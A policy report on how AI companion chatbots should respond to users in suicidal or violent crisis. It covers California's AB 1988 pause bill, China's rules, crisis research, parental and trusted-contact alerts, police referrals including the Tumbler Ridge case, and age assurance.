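In a crisis interruption pause, the operator suspends a chatbot's replies after signs of crisis, hoping that the user will calm down or contact a person. Without such a pause, a chatbot usually keeps talking after it refers someone to help. A routine break comes after a set time whatever the user has said, but a crisis pause closes the whole conversation because of something the user disclosed. In 2026 the California Assembly passed AB 1988, the Preventing AI User Self Endangerment (PAUSE) Act, which would require crisis pauses.

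### What AB 1988 would have required

Suppose a man tells his companion chatbot that he wants to kill himself, and the operator's monitoring system classes this as a credible crisis expression. Under the April 2026 text, which GovBuddy reproduces, the chatbot must immediately tell him that it has detected such an expression and warn him that a second one within 72 hours will suspend its replies until a human moderator has reviewed what he wrote. The same message must acknowledge his distress without judging him, encourage him to seek human support, and display the 988 crisis line's call, text and chat options.

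At 11:05 he writes that he means it, and the pause begins at once. A new message explains that the pause is meant to interrupt rumination, or going over the same distressing thoughts again and again. The operator may not lift the pause until a moderator has read his statements in context, chosen a course of action under the operator's published policy, and recorded the reasons. The moderator could let the chat resume, suspend or cancel his account, or notify a contact or the authorities. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the bill requires only that a human take "a hard look" at the conversation and does not dictate the outcome.

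The operator must not describe the pause to the user as a punishment, violation or enforcement action, or give him a diagnosis, a label or an assessment of his risk. The ban on diagnosis makes sense because the detector may be wrong about him. The ban on punitive language is harder to follow because the first message has to warn him that he will lose access to the chatbot if he repeats himself. That sounds like a penalty whatever the operator calls it, and the moderator may in fact cancel his account.

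The 72-hour window also produces odd results. This man loses access to the chatbot in five minutes, perhaps before he has read the details for 988. Someone who mentions suicide every fourth day gets a warning each time and never reaches a moderator. A user who threatens to hurt an ex-partner gets the same messages, which are plainly written for someone else and include the suggestion that a crisis counsellor may help them feel less alone. Stopping the chatbot may well be right in that case, since it could be helping the user plan the attack.

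The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses many of the state's therapists, noticed some of these gaps. According to its *Bill Analysis* (2026), the board's policy committee recommended supporting the bill, but staff asked the office of Assemblymember Gail Pellerin, the bill's author, what evidence supported the 72 hours. They also asked whether she would add training requirements for moderators and a time limit for their review. Pellerin did not amend the bill again.

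### The 20-minute version and the fate of the bill

The first draft, from February 2026, involved no moderator. According to BillTrack50's (2026) summary, the chatbot would respond with sympathy, give the 988 details and warn that it might pause the conversation. If the user then escalated or made another crisis statement, the chatbot would stop for 20 minutes and display messages encouraging the user to seek human support.

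With a fixed pause, the user knows when the chat will resume, no stranger reads it, and the operator pays almost nothing. But after 20 minutes the same chatbot resumes with the same persona, and nobody has checked whether the user is safe or whether the chatbot had been making things worse. The April version added that check but set no upper limit on the wait.

No member voted against the bill in the three Assembly committees that considered it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill's only registered opponent, the cable industry group, objected to the definition of a companion chatbot, not to the pause. CalMatters' bill tracker lists nine minutes of discussion in the privacy committee and one minute on the Assembly floor, so legislators probably didn't examine the psychology in much depth.

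AB 1988 reached the Senate on 21 May 2026 and, as far as the public record shows, went no further. GovBuddy lists hearings on 12, 22 and 26 June, all cancelled at Pellerin's request. The legislative session ended on 31 August, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026). This was the second year of a two-year session, when unfinished bills lapse, so the bill almost certainly died in committee.

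### China's rule on human takeover

China considered a more drastic measure and then dropped it. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. Under the draft, a user's clear mention of self-harm would have triggered a "manual takeover of the conversation" by a human (Singer and Sheehan, 2026, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*). In a takeover, someone from the operator replaces the chatbot in the same chat whether or not the user agrees, whereas a handoff to a counsellor requires the user's agreement. AB 1988's moderator need never speak to the user.

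Singer and Sheehan call the requirement striking and logistically complicated. They also cite legal scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse. Someone who fears being watched would be especially likely to react badly.

The final rules came out on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) confirms that the regulators removed the mandatory takeover, and interprets this as one of several changes that made the rules more flexible. Article 13 now requires two levels of response. When a user shows extreme emotions, the operator must promptly generate soothing content and encourage the user to seek help. When life is at risk, the operator must intervene, for instance by providing assistance, and promptly contact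 the user's guardian or emergency contact.

Translators differ on when the second level applies. In Geopolitechs' English version, the user "clearly expresses an intention" to commit suicide or self-harm. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation, refers to a clearly apparent, life-threatening situation such as carrying out self-harm or suicide. An operator following that version might wait for signs that the user was already acting, which could be too late. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum fine at about $30,000 when a violation harms someone's life or health. That is a small sum for a large company, but regulators can also order it to stop providing the service.

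| Rule | What happens to the chat | Which other people get involved |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1988, February 2026 | The chatbot stops for 20 minutes after a repeated or escalating statement | None, unless the user contacts someone |
| AB 1988, April 2026 | The chatbot stops after a second statement within 72 hours, until a review is complete | A moderator, who reads the chat |
| China's draft | A person replaces the chatbot | A member of staff, who talks to the user |
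| China's final rules | The chatbot may continue, with soothing content and encouragement to seek help | A guardian or emergency contact, if life is at risk |

### The argument for interruption

The findings at the start of AB 1988 state that suicidal crises are often short and that the conversation feeds the user's rumination while the crisis lasts. They argue that a pause interrupts the rumination and leads the user to turn to people, who can help. The bill says that "crisis counseling research" supports time-based pauses but does not name any studies.

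The first claim has the best support. Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009), in *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, interviewed 82 patients after a suicide attempt. Nearly half said that ten minutes or less had passed between the first thought of suicide in that episode and the attempt. The study relied on survivors' memories of a distressing day, and many of them had probably thought about suicide earlier in their lives. The figure also measures how quickly people act, so it doesn't show how soon the danger passes.

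Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues (2023) measured duration more directly in *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking*. They followed 105 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for six weeks, sometimes questioning them every ten minutes for an hour. Periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. Intent tended to fade sooner than desire. A person's current intent helped predict their intent for two or three hours, while their current desire helped predict their desire for about 20 hours.

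This is good evidence that a delay can help, but it also suggests that the 20-minute pause is too short. If episodes last two hours on average and are equally likely to end at any moment, about 85% of those under way when a pause begins will continue after it ends. Most users would return to the chatbot while still in danger. A pause of several hours would outlast more episodes but would leave the user without the chatbot for longer.

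The second claim, that the chat feeds rumination, is true of some conversations. *Co-Rumination in the Friendships of Girls and Boys* (Rose, 2002) found that young people who dwelt on their problems at length when talking with friends had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. The study could not show whether the habit or the symptoms came first. A chatbot that can keep talking indefinitely and tends to agree seems likely to encourage the same habit. But talking can also help. Gould, Kalafat and colleagues (2007) studied 1,085 suicidal callers to American crisis lines and found that their hopelessness and intent to die decreased during the calls.

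The callers were talking to trained people, and a chatbot may not have the same effect. Still, the result shows that talking about suicide need not deepen a crisis. Whether the user is better off without the chatbot depends on what it has been saying, which AB 1988 does not take into account. Stopping a chatbot that calls suicide a release removes a danger. But some recent models keep asking whether the user is safe, and stopping one of those ends the only checks on the user's safety.

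The closest evidence on whether a pause would break the rumination comes from laboratory experiments on mood. Nolen-Hoeksema and Morrow (1993) had people spend eight minutes thinking either about their feelings or about unrelated things, such as places and objects. Among those who were already moderately depressed, the first task worsened their mood and the second improved it. A few minutes can therefore change someone's mood, but the people who felt better had been given something else to think about. A paused chatbot offers only a short message and some links on an otherwise empty screen. Someone alone at night may keep ruminating, and may start to ruminate about being locked out as well.

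The bill also seems to be based on the wrong lesson from crisis lines. According to its findings, most calls are brief and focus on de-escalation, grounding and connection, all of which happen through talking. The bill's sponsor, Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, told legislators that "timely human intervention" can reduce the risk of harm within minutes. That may be true, but a moderator reading a transcript is not intervening in that sense without also contacting the user or sending help.

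The last claim, that the user turns to people, is the weakest. Most users in crisis are reluctant to use the services a chatbot recommends. Someone who would rather keep talking to a chatbot than call 988 might call if the conversation is paused, but nobody seems to have tested this. The user could also open a different chatbot, search the web, or sit alone.

If a chatbot is helping someone plan a suicide, pausing the conversation is worthwhile even if the user then contacts nobody. If the chatbot is harmless or mildly helpful, nearly all the benefit of a pause has to come from the user contacting a person, and there is little reason to expect that they will.

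### Barriers and conversations

Supporters of delay can cite one of the better-established findings in suicide prevention, that physical barriers save lives at places where people have repeatedly died by suicide. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* (Pirkis, Too and colleagues, 2015) pooled the available studies and found that restricting access was associated with about 90% fewer suicides a year at those places. Most people who are stopped do not later die by suicide. *Where Are They Now?* (Seiden, 1978) traced 515 people who had been stopped from attempting suicide at one such place over more than three decades, and found that about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes.

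A physical barrier works because it separates a person from the means of self-harm, and because the alternatives take time or effort, during which the crisis may pass. A chatbot is seldom the means, so pausing it leaves the person with whatever was already within reach. The person can also switch to another chatbot in seconds for free, whereas someone stopped by a physical barrier may have to travel to find another opportunity.

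The conversation may be what is keeping a user in crisis from harming themselves. Some people reach out partly because they want a reason to wait, and pausing the conversation takes that reason away.

Barriers also don't require anyone to identify who is suicidal, because the same railing is there for everyone, and it barely inconveniences people who were never in danger. A pause depends on a detector, so it will also interrupt people who were not at risk.

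The comparison works best when the chatbot is supplying information about methods, encouraging the attempt or helping with a goodbye letter. The chatbot is then contributing to the harm, and stopping that should help. But the operator can do this by making the chatbot refuse to do these things, without ending the rest of the conversation.

Pirkis and colleagues also found that signs and crisis phones encouraging people at these places to seek help were associated with roughly half as many suicides. This is encouraging for chatbots that refer users to crisis services. But the signs and phones gave people a way to reach someone without ending a conversation they were already having, so the finding does not show that pausing the conversation adds any benefit to a referral.

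### Abandonment at the worst moment

The most serious objection to a pause is that it abandons the user. Someone who already feels like a burden finally admits to suicidal thoughts, repeats them, and the chatbot stops replying. Even if the pause message is kind, the user may conclude that they are a burden even to a chatbot.

Users can find a companion comforting even when they know it is software, so losing it may still hurt. Supporters of pausing can reply, fairly, that the software was never competent to help. They can add that the on-screen message directs users to people who are, and that the warning keeps the silence from coming as a surprise. But the warning is also a threat of abandonment, which is only slightly better than pausing without notice.

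No study has measured how suicidal users react to a pause. One older trial suggests that contact matters even when it offers no treatment. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* (Motto and Bostrom, 2001) followed 843 patients who had declined further care after a hospital stay for depression or suicidal feelings. Half received short letters several times a year that expressed concern and asked nothing of them. These patients had a lower suicide rate in the first two years than those who got no letters. Later trials of similar messages have had mixed results, and letters from a hospital are very different from a conversation with a chatbot. Still, this literature gives little reason to think that pausing the conversation is the safer default.

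### Hiding distress and changing products

Users can also learn from the warning how to avoid the pause. A 16-year-old who has read it knows that if they write one more honest sentence within three days, the chat will end and a stranger will read it. The teenager can wait out the three days, use hints, or attribute the same thoughts to a fictional character. The operator then loses the signal that all its other protections depend on. Without the warning, the first pause would come unexplained, and users would soon tell each other about the rule anyway.

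Any response that users dislike encourages them to hide what triggered it, but a pause probably encourages this more, because users immediately lose a conversation they want and may get nothing in return.

Other users will switch to another chatbot. AB 1988 would have limited the legal alternatives because it would have applied to every companion chatbot available in California, but it could not easily have reached a model that someone downloads and runs on their own computer. In the simulated emergencies that JCOTS describes, general assistants did far better than products sold as companions. A pause that leads a suicidal user to switch from a general assistant to a companion product has therefore probably made things worse, and the first operator could tell from its records only that the conversation had stopped.

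### The moderators

AB 1988 requires a moderator to be a natural person and the operator's employee or agent, but sets no other qualification. A contractor with no experience of mental-health crises could therefore legally decide whether to restore the chat, cancel the account or call the authorities. A decision that is too lenient or too strict could be fatal, and the stalking suit against OpenAI alleges that a human reviewer made this kind of mistake.

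Supporters could reply that the moderator only applies a written policy, which clinicians can draft, and that an untrained person is still better than nobody. Because the bill uses the word "agent", an operator could also hire a crisis centre to do the reviews. That seems the best solution, but the bill neither requires nor encourages it, and a general moderation contractor is the cheapest option.

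The amount of review work is large but manageable. The following estimate is for a hypothetical product with 20 million weekly users in California, 0.15% of whom are at risk. It assumes that the detector flags 90% of the users at risk, and that half of those flagged correctly and a fifth of those flagged wrongly trigger a second flag within 72 hours. It also assumes that each review takes 15 minutes, including the written reasons, and that no user is paused twice in a week.

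| Per week | Detector wrongly flags 0.1% of other users | Detector wrongly flags 1% of other users |
|---|---|---|
| Users who get a warning | 47,000 | 227,000 |
| Users whose chat pauses | 17,500 | 53,500 |
| Share of paused users who are at risk | 77% | 25% |
| Hours of review | 4,375 | 13,375 |
| Full-time reviewers (40 hours each) | 109 | 334 |

Requiring a second flag greatly reduces the reviewers' work. A company with tens of millions of users could afford a few hundred reviewers. The legislature's fiscal analysis doesn't include the cost of review because it covers only costs to the state, mainly court costs.

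Users can face long waits even when an operator has enough reviewers for the average load. In the better case, 17,500 pauses a week is about 104 an hour, which would keep 26 reviewers busy around the clock. If pauses arrive at twice that rate between 11 p.m. and 2 a.m. and the operator still has 26 people on duty, 312 users will be waiting by 2 a.m. The last of them will wait about three hours, longer than a typical suicidal episode. The operator would need to double its night staff to avoid this, but AB 1988 sets no deadline that would force it to. A small operator that gets only one pause a week would still need about five full-time employees to keep someone available at every hour.

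### Ways to keep talking

In a crisis, an operator can keep the chatbot talking but drop its persona. Instead of playing, for example, "Sam", the cheerful flatmate, the chatbot would say plainly that it is software, stop claiming to care about or need the user, and concentrate on the danger. This reduces the pull of the relationship and makes the user less likely to think the chatbot is enough help. The change may also be upsetting. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users grieved for companions who no longer seemed like themselves. A sudden change of voice in a crisis could feel like a smaller version of that loss, so the chatbot should explain the change and keep its tone warm.

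Narrowing the topic deals more directly with harmful content. The chatbot stops role-play, refuses help with planning or goodbye letters, and talks only about staying safe, calming down and whom to contact. The safety plan that clinicians use is a model for this conversation. In it, a suicidal person lists their warning signs, things that distract them, people they can contact and ways to make their surroundings safer. Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018) studied 1,640 patients who came to veterans' emergency departments in the United States during a suicidal crisis. About 3% of those who made a safety plan and got follow-up calls showed suicidal behaviour in the next six months, compared with about 5% of those who received usual care. The study was not randomised, and staff made the plans and the calls, so it does not show that a chatbot can do the same, though a safety plan does give the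 user something to do, unlike a blank pause.

A narrowed chat still relies on the model that may have caused the trouble, and that model may drift back into agreeing with the user's despair. The operator can reduce this risk by starting a fresh model that sees a short factual summary of the chat instead of the full transcript.

The third option is for the chatbot to stay in the conversation until a human joins. It asks whether the user would like to talk to a counsellor, explains who that would be and what they would see, and keeps to the narrow topic while the user waits. This is the human takeover that China abandoned, but with the user's agreement, which addresses most of Daum's objection. It also gives the user the human contact that supporters of a pause only hope will follow. The main limit is the supply of counsellors, and an operator that cannot find one within a reasonable time should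 tell the user rather than leave them waiting.

For most crises, the best default seems to be for the chatbot to keep talking in a plain voice on a narrow topic, with a human joining if the user agrees. This still stops harmful replies but avoids most of the abandonment a pause can cause. Users would also have less reason to hide their distress, because disclosing it would not end the conversation. The case for this default rests largely on reasoning, since no trial has compared these designs with a pause.

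Stopping the chat entirely is still justified when the chatbot itself is the danger and the operator can't correct it quickly. If the chatbot has just encouraged a suicide, or keeps returning to a delusion after the operator has narrowed the topic, stopping is safer than letting it reply again. Stopping is also justified when a user is using the chatbot to plan violence. An operator that stops the chat for any of these reasons should have a trained person contact the user within minutes, tell the user when to expect that contact, and meanwhile display resources such as a crisis line's text box and the user's own safety plan.

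## Telling a parent, a trusted contact or the authorities

A suicidal user may decline every referral and still need someone to check on them. The operator can then notify a parent, a trusted contact or the authorities. Unlike a referral or a handoff, a notification does not require the user to act or agree at the time. It can bring help to people who would never call a hotline, but it can also reveal a secret to the person the user was hiding it from.

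### Who finds out

An operator can alert its own staff, a parent with a linked account, a contact the user has chosen, or the police and other emergency services. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) and its announcement of Trusted Contact describe what the company does in each case. Adam's Law will add duties towards children and their parents.

| Recipient | Who decides, and on what evidence | How fast | What the user learns |
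|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's staff | Automated systems, on signs of danger or of a breach of the rules | OpenAI aims for under an hour in Trusted Contact cases | That OpenAI has banned the account, if it does so |
| A parent with a linked account | Trained reviewers, on possible signs of acute distress | "As soon as practicable", once Adam's Law applies | That the operator is notifying the parent, once Adam's Law applies |
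| A contact the user chose | The user in advance, then trained reviewers, on a serious concern about self-harm | Soon after the review | Before the review, that OpenAI may notify the contact |
| The police | Specialised reviewers, on an imminent and credible risk to other people | No stated target | OpenAI describes no notice to the user |

Staff reviewers control the other three routes, so strangers read the user's words before a parent or police officer hears anything.

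OpenAI does not normally report suicidal adults to the police. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article on an arrest in Florida, explains that the company reports threats against other people but not self-harm. This policy is defensible because a police visit can frighten or endanger someone in crisis. But if an adult has begun a suicide attempt and never named a trusted contact, ChatGPT only advises them to call for help.

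### What Adam's Law requires

The notification duties in Adam's Law begin on 1 July 2027 and are weaker than some press accounts suggest. They apply when an operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will engage in suicide or self-harm. According to the text on GovBuddy, the operator must then take at least one of two steps:

- notify the parent, if the parent's account is connected to the child's and the notice does not risk a threat of serious harm to the child;
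- give the child streamlined access to 988 or an equivalent helpline, for instance through the child's own device.

Because one step is enough, an operator can comply by offering the helpline every time and never alerting a parent.

The helpline is also the easier choice for the operator, because it costs little and nobody has to judge whether a parent is dangerous. A prominent button that dials 988 would probably qualify, which is only slightly more than the referral the law requires in less urgent cases. People in crisis seldom follow such referrals, so a child in the greatest danger may get little extra help. But requiring operators to alert parents in every case would be worse for some children, because the alert would sometimes go to an abuser.

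An operator that notifies a parent must tell the child it has done so. Operators must also tell children with linked accounts beforehand, in language suited to their age, that a parent may hear about "potential risks" to their safety or well-being. That phrase covers much more than an imminent suicide attempt, so children may expect the operator to report things it would never report. The notification duties do not cover a child who threatens someone else.

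The operator has separate duties once it has sent a parent such a notice, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on" conversations with the chatbot. It must notify a parent, if practicable, unless it has already done so. It must also keep the relevant conversations in a usable form for at least three years and may not delete the account during that time. A bereaved family could then find out what the chatbot wrote without depending on the operator's goodwill.

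In this second situation the operator cannot offer a helpline instead, and it must notify a parent whether or not the accounts are linked. However, lawmakers did not repeat the exception for serious harm. Suppose a girl survives a suicide attempt that she blames on her father's violence. The operator could notify her mother, if it can reach her, or argue that a dangerous notice is not "practicable", but that word normally means feasible rather than safe. The duty to keep records also has a gap. Arguably, an operator that offered only the helpline has given no "notice" and need not preserve the conversation unless it learns that the child went on to self-harm.

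### Parental alerts and Trusted Contact

OpenAI does more than the law requires. Since autumn 2025, parents have been able to link their accounts to a teenager's. They cannot read the teenager's conversations, but if reviewers confirm possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parents by email, text message or push notification. It shares only what it thinks they need to keep the teenager safe.

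In May 2026, OpenAI began to introduce Trusted Contact, a ChatGPT feature for adults. The user names one other adult, who must accept the invitation within a week. If the monitoring system detects a serious sign of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a short message. The message says that self-harm came up in a concerning way, asks the contact to check in, and links to advice on how to do so.

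Users agree to notification at a calmer time, which answers much of the objection that it is paternalistic. The warning may be useful even if OpenAI never messages the contact, since it gives the user a reason to approach a friend first and some words to use. But the people who most fear being a burden seem the least likely to enrol. Users can also remove their contact at any time, and OpenAI does not mention an exception for the period after a warning.

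A review that takes an hour is too slow for people who act within minutes of their first suicidal thought. But suicidal episodes often last longer than an hour, so a friend who calls soon after the review could still reach many users in time.

Other operators tell families less. Character.AI's Parental Insights feature, introduced in 2025, emailed parents a weekly summary of how long a teenager had spent on the app and with which characters. The summary did not serve as an alert or include what the teenager had written. China's rules are stricter than Adam's Law because they require the operator to contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is at risk, whatever the user's age.

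No operator seems to have published how many people use these features, how long alerts take in practice, or how many are false alarms. The main outside evidence is the Youth AI Safety Institute's disputed test, which produced no alerts. If its findings are right, the parents of some teenagers in danger believe their children are safe because they haven't received an alert.

### Reports to the police

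OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is about 15 a week from a service with 1.2 billion weekly users. The company believes the reports are helping to disrupt violent plots, but it did not disclose how many led to arrests, how many were mistaken, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to publishing those figures.

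Reports of child sexual exploitation are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for such reports in the first half of 2026. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they find it, and software can match known images. Threats of violence are harder to recognise, and US law gives companies more discretion over reporting them. Huxiu notes that the Stored Communications Act allows companies to disclose user data in an emergency but sets no specific safety standard, so companies choose their own thresholds for disclosure.

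In March 2026, a 25-year-old Florida man began writing to ChatGPT about a break-up, and soon described plans to rape and kill his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed two months of messages to the county sheriff in May (IT之家, *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了*, 2026, citing *USA Today*). Officers checked on the woman and found that he had also been harassing her by phone and text message. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and got eight years' probation.

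Rijo also describes the second case, which is less settled. A Brazilian farmer allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI's report reached Brazil through the FBI, and the authorities held him for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt.

The farmer's lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over his client's messages without ChatGPT's replies. A deputy who read the Florida file noticed the same omission. Investigators need both sides of the conversation because the replies could show that the user was writing fiction, or that the chatbot had encouraged the plan.

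Like OpenAI, Anthropic has reported at least one user. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas.

### Tumbler Ridge

In the worst known failure to make a report, OpenAI did not tell the police about a ChatGPT account that its automated system had flagged in June 2025. Reviewers read the conversations, and the company banned the account. In February 2026 the account's user, then 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before dying by suicide, according to police allegations in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

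OpenAI confirmed that staff considered reporting the account (CP24 (2026), in *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*). *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm that is suing the company, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that leaders overruled some who wanted to contact the Canadian police. Plaintiffs in new lawsuits blame the company's global affairs team for that decision, but OpenAI denies that the team was responsible (Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

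O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning". According to Edelson, the company told the *Globe and Mail* that it had a high threshold for contacting police because unannounced police visits could distress young people.

O'Leary also described a looser threshold, under which OpenAI may report a user even if they have not discussed a target, a means and a time. Mental-health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She wrote that the company would report the same account today under these criteria. OpenAI also promised a direct line to the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

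The last promise addresses another failure: the shooter had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released the shooter's name. A ban takes a tool away from a dangerous person, but it can also end the operator's ability to monitor them while alerting no one else.

O'Leary wrote on 26 February that experts had worked on the criteria "several months" earlier, which suggests that OpenAI had begun to loosen them before the shooting. She does not mention any new review of accounts the company had already banned, though such a review might have caught this one.

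OpenAI's chief executive apologised in April for not alerting the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting (Futurism, *Too Little, Too Late*). *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) counts 30 suits filed in early September over the shooting. British Columbia then sued OpenAI in California over the failure to warn (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). The province's attorney general has also asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026).

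The reviewers did not know which of many violent conversations would end in murder, and they should not be judged too harshly. But when many lives may be at stake, even a small chance of an attack can justify a report. If a needed report does 50 times as much good as an unnecessary one does harm, the operator should report any user with more than about a 2% chance of carrying out an attack. Among users right at that threshold, 49 of every 50 reported would never have attacked anyone. The threshold also depends on how often the police could prevent an attack after a report. If they could prevent only one in five, a needed report would do less good on average, and the threshold would rise to about 9%. Nobody knows whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting in February.

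### What clinicians must do

Therapists have faced the same conflict between safety and confidentiality for half a century. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her two months later. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

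California later limited the duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist can meet it by making reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police. Laws in other states vary, and some permit a warning but don't require one. If patients threaten only themselves, California therapists may break confidentiality but have no general duty to warn relatives.

OpenAI's criteria are now broader than California's duty in that the company may report a user who has named no target, but narrower in that it does not describe any practice of warning the person at risk. Telling the police may not be enough, as the Tarasoff case showed.

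It is reasonable to expect less of an operator than of a therapist. A therapist knows who the patient is, can ask follow-up questions, is trained to assess risk, and usually explains the limits of confidentiality at the first session. An operator's reviewer has only a transcript and perhaps an email address. But users also have less protection when they confide in a chatbot. No professional privilege covers what they write, and no licensing board disciplines a reviewer who reports someone carelessly.

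A fair arrangement would be as open about the limits of confidentiality as a therapist is. The operator would explain early on, in a sentence or two, what it may disclose, to whom and in which circumstances. It would share nothing else with outsiders unless the law required it.

### Whether expected notification deters disclosure

People may confide less in a chatbot if they expect its operator to tell someone, just as fear of the consequences keeps some from seeking help from other people. No published study seems to have tested this with chatbots, so the best evidence comes from medicine.

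Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) had 562 Californian teenagers listen to a recording of a doctor's visit. Some heard the doctor promise complete confidentiality, some heard a promise with exceptions for danger, and the rest heard no promise. About 72% of those promised complete confidentiality were willing to return to that doctor, compared with 62% of those who heard the exceptions. Telling teenagers about the exceptions seems to put off some but not most, though the doctor in this study was imaginary and the teenagers were not in a crisis.

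The evidence on violence is more troubling. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states as they adopted different laws and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%. This could happen if patients avoid treatment or stop mentioning violent thoughts, or if therapists turn away dangerous patients. But this is one study of a rare outcome, and other differences between the states may have affected the result.

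Whether alerts are worthwhile depends on how many people they deter from confiding and how much they help the rest. Suppose that 100 suicidal teenagers would confide in a chatbot that never told anyone, and that 20 of them would then get help from an adult. If alerts raised the chance of help from 20% to 50% and a seventh of the teenagers stopped confiding, as in Ford's experiment, about 43 would get help. More than 60 would have to stop confiding before alerts reduced the number who got help. But if alerts raised the chance of help only to 25%, the benefit would disappear once 20 stopped confiding. All the figures except the seventh are guesses, and the calculation leaves out children whom an alert would put in danger.

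Operators should find out whether alerts lead parents to do something useful. They should also reserve alerts for serious danger and make this clear to users, so that a teenager who is merely sad does not expect the operator to message their parents.

### Four hard cases

**Abuse at home.** A 14-year-old tells a chatbot that she will kill herself tonight because her father beats her. Her account is linked to his. The exception in Adam's Law clearly applies, so the operator should connect her to a helpline without alerting him. But reviewers know this only because she mentioned the beatings. If she had just written that she could not go on, the operator might have alerted him. The chatbot could reduce this risk by asking whether it is safe to tell her father. The operator could let children name a second adult, such as an aunt, when they first link an account. The chatbot should also encourage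 her to tell a teacher, because American teachers must report suspected abuse and operators generally have no such duty.

Suppose a 16-year-old boy is suicidal after another boy broke up with him, and his parents don't know he is gay. An alert without a transcript would not directly reveal that he is gay, but his parents would ask what was wrong and might search his phone. Adam's Law would also require the operator to keep the conversation after an alert, and it does not stop parents from requesting their child's data under California's privacy law. Being outed could amount to serious harm if his parents might hit him or throw him out, but probably not if they would only be upset. If he says he is afraid of them, the operator should believe him, because it has no better evidence and the law allows it to use the helpline instead. If he is about to attempt suicide, isn't afraid of his parents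 and won't contact anyone, the operator should alert them despite his embarrassment.

If a 13-year-old signs up without a parent's knowledge, the operator has no parent to alert and may not know the child's real name, so under Adam's Law it must offer the helpline. When OpenAI launched parental controls in 2025, it was still working out when to call emergency services if it could not reach a parent. An internet connection gives only a rough location, so a trained person should join the chat, if the child agrees, and ask where the child is and who is nearby. Trusted Contact is closed to children, but opening it to teenagers would help those whose parents will never link an account.

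A false alarm can send armed police to a user's home. For example, a screenwriter might spend three weeks drafting a film about a school attack, mostly in the attacker's voice, and a reviewer who cannot tell whether the plan is real might report it. If the police received only the writer's messages, they would not see ChatGPT's replies about pacing and dialogue. Sending them both sides of the conversation would make this mistake less likely. Looking for other evidence before the visit would also help, as the Florida police did when they compared the analyst's chats with his texts to his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI lets users appeal a ban, but it does not describe any way for them to learn about or contest a report to the police.

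## Establishing age and keeping children out

An operator must know that a user is a child before it can alert a parent or apply most of the protections in Adam's Law. *Age assurance* is any way of establishing a user's age or age band. It need not reveal who the user is, because an outside checker can confirm that someone is over 18 without passing on a name. It is separate from parental consent, which determines whether a child may use a product.

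### How operators establish age

| Method | How it works | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The user types a birth date or ticks a box | Children lie, and nothing contradicts them |
| Device or app-store signal | The operating system sends the app an age band that someone entered when setting up the device | The entry is false, or a child borrows an adult's device |
| Prediction from behaviour | A model infers age from how and when a person uses the account | Some adults behave like teenagers, and some teenagers like adults |
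| Face estimation | Software guesses age from a selfie | People near the cut-off often land on the wrong side |
| Documents | A checker reads an identity card or consults a bank record | Some adults have no documents, and some children borrow them |

Self-declaration is the weakest method. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found in 2022 that about a third of 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile had one that gave their age as 18 or over.

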